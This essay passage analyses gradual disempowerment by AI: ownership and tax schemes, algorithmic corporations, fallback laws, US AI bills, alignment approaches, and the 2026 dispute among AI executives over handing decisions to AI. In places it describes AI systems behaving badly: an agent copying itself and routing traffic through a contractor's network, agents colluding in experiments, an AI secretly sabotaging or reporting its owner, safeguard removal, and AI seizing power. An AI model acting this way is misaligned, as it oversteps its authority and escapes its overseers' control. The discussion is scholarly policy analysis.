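### Payments or ownership

Governments could distribute the revenue as income or use it to buy people a stake in AI. These options might leave people with very different amounts of influence even if they were worth the same amount of money.

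| Scheme | How a government could take it away | Who votes on what AI companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | Cut it in the next budget | The companies' existing owners |
| National fund that pays everyone a dividend | Cut or redirect the dividend | Officials who run the fund |
| Personal shares that people can sell | Confiscate or tax them | Each holder, until they sell |
| Personal shares that people can't sell | Confiscate or tax them | Each holder, permanently |

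In section five's illustration, workers would need to own 54% of the AI to keep their share of income. If a national fund held that stake for them, officials would control most of the AI economy, which shifts the burden onto the state. If workers held the shares themselves, they would have a majority, but most small shareholders don't vote. If only a tenth of the workers voted and all the other owners did, the workers would cast 10.5% of the votes. To win against united opposition, more than 85% of the workers would have to vote the same way.

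Personal shares that people can't sell therefore seem the best way to preserve their influence, provided that they can pool their votes in something like a trade union. These shares are also the most paternalistic option, since even someone with urgent medical bills couldn't sell them. None of these schemes gives people the power to strike. Subsidised jobs might, but only if someone would miss the work.

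### Should AI systems hold property?

Governments could also permanently ban AI systems from owning wealth. This would keep wealth under human ownership, which would address one of Beren's worries, but the owners could still leave decisions to AI.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for nearly the opposite approach. They worry that when an AI agent causes harm, nobody will be able to tell which agent did it. In their opening story, a user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved the connection.

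Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. It would work like this:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp and gives its digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager gives other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100.
3. Before dealing with an agent, a business checks a public registry, which confirms in a fraction of a second what the agent may do.
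4. Any action with a valid certificate leads back to the A-corp and its owner. An action without one has no legal force as an act of the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before they take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that they have. Governments could start with areas such as finance and healthcare. Arbel and colleagues also expect the threat of lawsuits to influence the AI systems directly. An A-corp that pays damages has less money for computing power, whatever its goals are, so its managers would have a reason to choose their subordinates carefully, and careless A-corps would go bankrupt.

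They consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating a growing share of the economy's resources. They reply that without A-corps, the returns from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, and voters could ban them from critical sectors or limit their size until they had earned trust.

Arbel and colleagues are right that a registered A-corp is easier to tax than an anonymous swarm of agents. But their reply depends on voters keeping real power over a government that may need them less and less. The bankruptcies they count on would eliminate unprofitable A-corps but wouldn't favour the ones whose owners understand them. Arbel and colleagues even suggest that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay the AI a "salary" by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals, which would in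 effect make the AI an owner.

The registry would be useful even without the rest of the scheme. It would link agents to the people responsible for them and show how much business the agents do, which would supply some of the missing data on AI's share of the economy.

### Delegates, faster consultation and fallback

Some proposals would use AI to strengthen democracy. An AI delegate would represent one person in public consultations or negotiations that are too numerous or too fast for her to follow. For example, it could read every planning application in her town and object to the ones she would oppose.

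Delegates would make mistakes, and these would be much more likely to change a decision if they leaned in one direction. Suppose 55% of a town's residents oppose a new data centre. If every delegate has a random one-in-ten chance of misreporting its owner's view, reported opposition is 54% and the majority survives. If the only errors are that delegates report a tenth of the opponents as supporters, reported opposition drops to 49.5% and the data centre goes ahead. Delegates built on the same model could easily share such a bias. The town could check their reports by interviewing a random sample of residents in person. It would need to do this regularly, because people who never read the applications wouldn't notice the errors.

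Governments could also consult people faster, perhaps by putting questions to a randomly chosen panel within days instead of holding a year-long inquiry. This would help when automated agencies change their rules overnight, but it would also make it easier for a week of AI-written propaganda to influence the law. For decisions that are hard to undo, a government could ask the panel again a month later and act only if its answer had not changed.

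Requiring fallback capacity has the more modest aim of ensuring that people can switch an AI system off and still cope. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't ensure this, because its stop button has to halt the system in a safe state, but nobody has to be able to do the system's work afterwards. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the Act's duties apply, contracts will determine whether people can actually take over, if anything does.

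A fallback law could let people provide a more basic service than the machines do. The payroll company could meet a minimum standard by paying everyone the same as last month and correcting the differences later, which would take far fewer than the 200 programmers it would need to replace its agents. If five extra staff cost $750,000 a year and a long failure without them would cost $10 million, hiring them saves money on average if the chance of such a failure exceeds 7.5% a year. A company that thinks the chance is lower will cut them, even if its customers would bear much of the damage, so there is a good case for a legal minimum. The law would have to specify how quickly the fallback must start and how long it must last, and stop ten companies from counting the same 50 contractors as their backup staff.

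### The bills before the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

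| Proposal | What sets it apart | Possible effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little, unless evaluators choose to study it |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could delay a model, but not limit how organisations use it afterwards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could give institutions more time and make vendors more careful |

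The measures that Transformer describes regulate the companies that develop models. None is aimed at dependence on AI, so the last column is an inference from what the proposals would do. A hospital could buy an approved, carefully evaluated model and still end up with no radiologists who can work without it.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to helping, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A vendor might therefore insist that customers review its agents' work properly. But if an agent caused a payroll fault by following its instructions exactly, this liability might not apply. Limits on the growth of capabilities would reduce the pressure to replace people, at least for a while. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

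### Why it is hard to act alone

Any limit that makes AI less profitable gives companies a reason to get around it and rival countries an advantage. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. One restricts automation and grows by 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 4%. After 35 years, the cautious country's output has doubled, so its people are much better off, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from half to about a third. It may have preserved its citizens' influence over their government but lost much of its influence over the world.

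Larger countries can also put pressure on smaller ones. When several European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs, and Irwin and colleagues expect a similar fight over token taxes. They suggest that groups of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed both its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. The EU's market is so large that most companies would rather comply than leave. However, the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties before they took effect. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a wider trend of governments loosening AI rules to promote innovation and competitiveness.

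Limits that apply to anyone who sells in a country, wherever the seller is based, are the most likely to last. A token tax on local customers or a fallback rule for local hospitals would cost foreign and domestic vendors about the same. Rules that apply only to domestic producers are easier to undercut. Armies are the hardest case, because a country can't use access to its market to make a rival keep human soldiers. It would need a treaty and a way to check what software the rival's drones were running.

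## How these proposals compare with other approaches to alignment

A law can bind every firm in a country, but most alignment researchers work on one AI system at a time. Many of them worry mainly about an AI that pursues its own goals, and solving that problem wouldn't necessarily stop people from slowly losing influence to AI systems that follow instructions.

The table compares six approaches by what they align, with whom, and what could still go wrong if they worked.

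| Approach | What it aligns | With whom | Failure it would prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | One AI system | Its user or operator | An AI pursues goals of its own | What users ask for, and what their choices add up to |
| Corrigibility | One AI system | The people responsible for it | An AI resists correction or shutdown | Whether anyone wants to correct it or can manage without it |
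| Good values of its own | One AI system | A moral standard | An AI helps its user do wrong | Who picks the standard, and what happens if it is mistaken |
| Democratic alignment | The rules that AI systems follow | The public | A few companies impose their values on everyone | How to combine conflicting views, and whether companies comply |
| Ecosystem alignment | AI systems, firms and institutions together | Everyone they affect | Acceptable parts form a harmful whole | How to do it |
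| Slowing development | Nothing directly | Nobody in particular | Change outruns people's ability to respond | What to do with the extra time |

Better interfaces and empowerment objectives also change one system at a time, while laws and taxes come closer to ecosystem alignment.

### Whose wishes count

*Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, distinguishes "loyalty", which is alignment with a particular person or organisation, from "sovereignty", which is alignment with humanity broadly. Loyalty is easier to sell because the customer who pays for it gets the benefit. Few firms would pay extra for an AI that put humanity's interests ahead of their own.

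An AI with good values of its own would depend less on having a good user, but reasonable people disagree about which values are good. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates this question from the technical one of making an AI follow a set of values. Either experts or the people AI affects could choose the values. Training on human ratings doesn't determine who chooses, since experts could still decide which ratings to use.

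Nobody can prove which values are right, so supporters of a public choice argue that a fair procedure might give people another reason to accept the result. Some also think that large groups reach better answers, and cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if they all copied one chatbot that was right 55% of the time, the majority would be right only 55% of the time.

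Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that the theorem could also be used to support relying on a large panel of experts. They suspect that neither experts nor the public would be enough alone, and favour combining them, with safeguards against a monopoly on AI. The safeguards matter because an assistant's refusal hardly coerces a user who can switch to another assistant, but could coerce her if there were no other.

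### A hundred firms with obedient AI

Suppose an economy has 100 equal firms, each with an AI that does whatever the owner asks. A firm that replaces its staff saves $4 million a year. Each owner would pay $10 million a year to keep living in a country where ordinary people have real influence, but every firm that replaces its staff removes a hundredth of that influence.

Replacing the staff therefore saves an owner $4 million and costs them $100,000 in lost influence, so every owner does it. Once all 100 have, each has saved $4 million and lost something worth $10 million. No owner wanted this result, and it happened even though every AI obeyed. The numbers are invented, and many real owners would probably value other people's influence less.

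**Intent alignment** wouldn't prevent the loss. An AI that only carried out instructions might never mention it. If an owner asked whether replacing her staff was in her interest, a truthful AI would have to say yes, because she comes out $3.9 million ahead whatever the other 99 owners do. It could also warn her about the loss ahead, but it couldn't stop the other owners from replacing their staff.

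With **corrigibility**, every owner can still switch the AI off, but an owner who does so must rehire the staff and give up $3.9 million a year while the other firms keep using AI. Corrigible AI would make disempowerment easier to reverse if the owners ever acted together, but it gives none of them a reason to go first.

An AI with **good values** could recognise the problem and refuse to help. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter imagines an AI that refuses to help its users replace people, and doubts that any company would want it. If 30 of the 100 systems refused, their owners could buy from another vendor. If every vendor's AI refused, the staff would keep their jobs, but a handful of AI developers would be setting the whole country's employment policy.

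**Democratic alignment** could stop the loss, because one rule would apply to all 100 firms and leave every owner $6 million a year better off than without it. But someone would have to ask the public about staffing specifically. A panel that discussed how chatbots should answer questions about religion wouldn't learn anything about it. A government that still listened to voters, including those who had lost their jobs, would also have to enforce the rule.

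**Ecosystem alignment** is the only approach in the table that focuses on the combined effect. Researchers would track how much influence people still had across all 100 firms, and somebody with authority over the firms would then have to act. A small team at OpenAI studies a related question about institutions. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) describes the team's overall goal as working out how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. The team's work is research, and the laws and taxes in section ten are the most likely tools for acting on what it finds.

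*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to **slow the pace at which they improve their models**. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. A slowdown would help if businesses were still waiting for an AI good enough to replace their staff, but it wouldn't stop them from using one that already exists. Most US businesses don't use AI yet, so they could go on adopting existing models for years even if improvement stopped.

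The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, goes further and wants development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. If "solved" means that each AI does what its operator intends, the pause would end when the hundred firms had AI that obeys them.

### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning each AI system separately won't be enough.

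*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment "does not compose", so a group of aligned systems isn't necessarily an aligned group. Researchers could try to align the group directly, but the group would then have to deal with people, institutions and other groups, and they would have to establish alignment again at every level.

Großmann draws on several recent experiments:

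- In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, each agent had a position it held by default. Pressure to conform could still push the whole population to the opposite position.
- Shen and colleagues built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations met business goals better than single systems did, but scored worse on the constitution's ethical principles.
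- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel for messages. The agents sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals, and the group did worse, though talk of collusion didn't always lead to collusion.

The business experiment most closely resembles the hundred firms, and it is also evidence against relying on good values alone. But Großmann admits that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Small flaws in each agent might have caused the group's problems, and if so, better alignment of individuals would still help.

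People who disagree think aligned AI would give humanity the means to solve the remaining problems. One participant in the online discussion sees a corrigible AI as an extension of its user. In this view, using one is more like gaining prosthetic legs than being carried in a sedan chair, because it makes people more capable themselves. Another argues that an AI that serves a person well would work to prevent gradual disempowerment, which threatens her.

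One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that even a fully aligned AI representative for every person might not be enough, but was unsure. The answer depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Suppose several small states in an arms race all have brilliant AI diplomats. The diplomats might find a treaty no human had thought of. They might also compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw, or a weaker state might reject a good treaty for fear that its cleverer neighbours had hidden a trap in it.

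If the owners of the hundred firms cooperated by promising to keep human staff, the promise would be worth $6 million a year to each of them, but any owner could gain $3.9 million by secretly breaking it. The promise would hold if owners expected to lose more than that by cheating. AI inspectors could make cheating easier to detect, though AI accountants could also help hide it.

Now suppose the owners value other people's influence at $3 million instead of $10 million. Once every firm has replaced its staff, each owner is $1 million better off, so there is no reason for their AI systems, however well aligned with them, to propose an agreement. The former staff may have excellent AI advisers too, but they have lost their influence and have little left to bargain with. Aligned AI could therefore be enough when its owners are among the losers, but it is much less likely to help when they gain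 and only other people lose.

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If an AI counts as aligned only when its actions turn out well for humanity, then aligned AI can't produce a harmful society. Großmann objects that this definition makes it impossible to judge whether an AI is aligned when it acts. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its users intended. If Transformers later caused terrible harm, that AI would become misaligned in hindsight. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known when they acted. Großmann similarly wants the target of alignment fixed in advance, and it is then hard to deny that harm could arise that the target doesn't cover.

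The preferences an AI is meant to follow may also change. If years of living with AI make people more willing to let it run things, an AI that follows their current wishes will take on more control. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". The AI could then satisfy everyone's preferences at each step while helping to shape them.

Großmann's other claim, that alignment can't be solved, is less convincing when applied to disempowerment. It relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can check every possible program for a given property. Engineers can't check every possible bridge design either, but they build safe bridges by sticking to designs they can check. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and sees alignment research as useful risk control that shouldn't delay work on institutions.

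### Obedience and concentrated power

An AI that reliably obeys also gives its operator more power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma about AGI. An AGI capable enough to overpower humanity might do so if it had the wrong goals, but if it did what its operators wanted, they could use it to overpower everyone else. They would need an obedient AI for this, because a plan with many steps fails if the system carrying it out pursues different goals.

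They also argue that reducing one risk increases the other in practice, but doesn't have to. Alignment comes in degrees, so an AI could be safe enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to help someone else do it. It could also be helpful enough for one catastrophic misuse while still being dangerous by itself.

It also matters whether an AI keeps up with changes in its operator's goals. Suppose a president takes office with respectable aims and later decides to stay in power illegally. An AI that had adopted only the original aims might refuse to help, while one that always updated to the president's latest wishes would help at every stage. Developers usually want the second kind because it is easier to correct, which makes it safer with a trustworthy president, but the same readiness to update makes it more dangerous in a case like this.

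Some methods for making AI behave well can also make it behave badly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare these methods by who can use them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to prompt it to break its rules. Customers who can train a model further, and anyone who downloads one with public weights, may be able to remove its safeguards with very little data. Changing a closed model's internal representations generally requires the developer's level of access. Training a model to be harmless is meant to reduce the risk of misuse, but they doubt that it will reliably prevent it. They don't measure how much these methods raise the risk, and they infer their conclusion about AGI from today's much weaker models.

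One way to keep AI from harming others on its operator's behalf is to align it with everyone whose interests matter morally. Such an AI would sometimes have to refuse its operator. If 100 firms all rented their AI from one vendor, it would also matter a great deal who at that vendor could change the system's definition of everyone's interests.

### When protecting people means disobeying them

An AI that protects human influence must choose how to respond when its user wants to reduce that influence. If an owner orders it to plan how to replace her staff, it could warn her and then comply. It would still be almost fully obedient, but the warning changes nothing in the example because she still gains $3.9 million. It could refuse, but she could find another AI. It could also report her to a regulator or secretly spoil the plan, which might save the jobs. But it would then be overruling people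 for their own good, and an AI that did this routinely would take for itself some of the human influence it was supposed to protect.

Corrigibility limits how much an AI can interfere to protect people, because the developer can retrain one that interferes too much. But if customers complain, the developer can also retrain an AI that interferes the right amount. Protections that exist only inside the AI last only as long as the developer is willing to lose sales over them, which is a reason to put at least the most important ones into law.

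Laws are much harder to test than AI systems, because nobody can repeat a country's history thousands of times to see how often its citizens lose their influence. A developer, by contrast, can give a model 3,000 randomly chosen requests of some risky kind. If it never misbehaves, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. This doesn't prove the model is safe, since at a million such requests a day it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. But the result is clear, and a team can get it in an afternoon and repeat the test on the next model.

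This difference probably leads researchers to study single systems even when they think institutions matter more. One participant in the online discussion calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" as a field. Simulations might help close the gap. Großmann describes a proposal to let AI agents share scarce computing power and test whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repairs stop them from using it up. A simulation of the hundred firms could test employment rules in the same way, though simulated workers might not strike, vote or riot as real ones would.

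### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading AI executives argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had raised the subject a month earlier in a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good. Ball "despises" this view. He argued that someone who held it five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI can do, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. He also conceded that he could be wrong, and that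 if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), published on 18 November, is a version of the lecture and presents his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's.

A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, insisting on human control causes avoidable deaths. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer.

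Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

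Rival executives disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He said he opposes AI that governs society but often welcomes AI that completes a task, such as driving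 a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. The remarks don't flatly contradict his reply, since he could want AI to run an intensive care ward and still want voters to govern the country.

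His distinction works less well for the hundred firms. Each AI there has the task of planning one firm's work, and the firm's owner can stop it at any time. People lose their influence even though nobody asks AI to govern anything. Altman's and Wang's principles don't clearly rule this out either, because every owner could truthfully say that a human was in control. The most relevant statement from any of them may be Amodei's remark that companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI that threaten severe job disruption. That would mean accepting less efficient firms, and whether people would make that sacrifice would test how serious they are about self-determination.

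### Can people freely give power away?

Suppose a country votes, after a full and honest debate, to let an AI set its interest rates, and can reverse that decision at any time. This looks more like delegation than disempowerment. The citizens still influence the outcome because they can replace the AI if they dislike the results, as a client can dismiss a fund manager.

A free transfer of power may wrong no one, but it still leaves people without power if they can't revoke it. For example, a person might freely and knowingly sign away all her future choices, and would then have no power. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. A similar objection would apply to a country that permanently handed its government to an AI, and it would be stronger because the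 losing voters and later generations never agreed to the transfer.

Some transfers of power to AI are useful only because people can't easily take them back. Two hostile countries might let an AI monitor a ceasefire on the condition that neither could switch it off during a crisis. A rule that every transfer must be revocable at once would forbid this arrangement, even though the arrangement might leave both peoples safer and with more control over their lives. Giving the AI this role for a fixed term would be a reasonable compromise.

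People can keep the right to take back authority from an AI after losing the practical ability to do so, as in the invented hospital example. A country that let AI set interest rates for 30 years might have no economists who had ever done the work. Its citizens might also have come to see human control as reckless, either as a sensible lesson from 30 good years or because they had grown dependent on AI. Their approval of AI control wouldn't be enough to show which.

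The hundred firms present a further difficulty. Each owner chooses freely and can revoke her transfer, but if she does so alone, she loses $3.9 million a year and restores a hundredth of what people have lost. The overall loss can be reversed only if the owners, or a government, can make many firms change course together.

A country could guard against some of this by making each transfer expire unless people renewed it. Supporters of the AI would then have to persuade people again every few years, and opponents would not have to organise a repeal. A drill before each vote, like those in section ten, would show whether refusing was still a real option.
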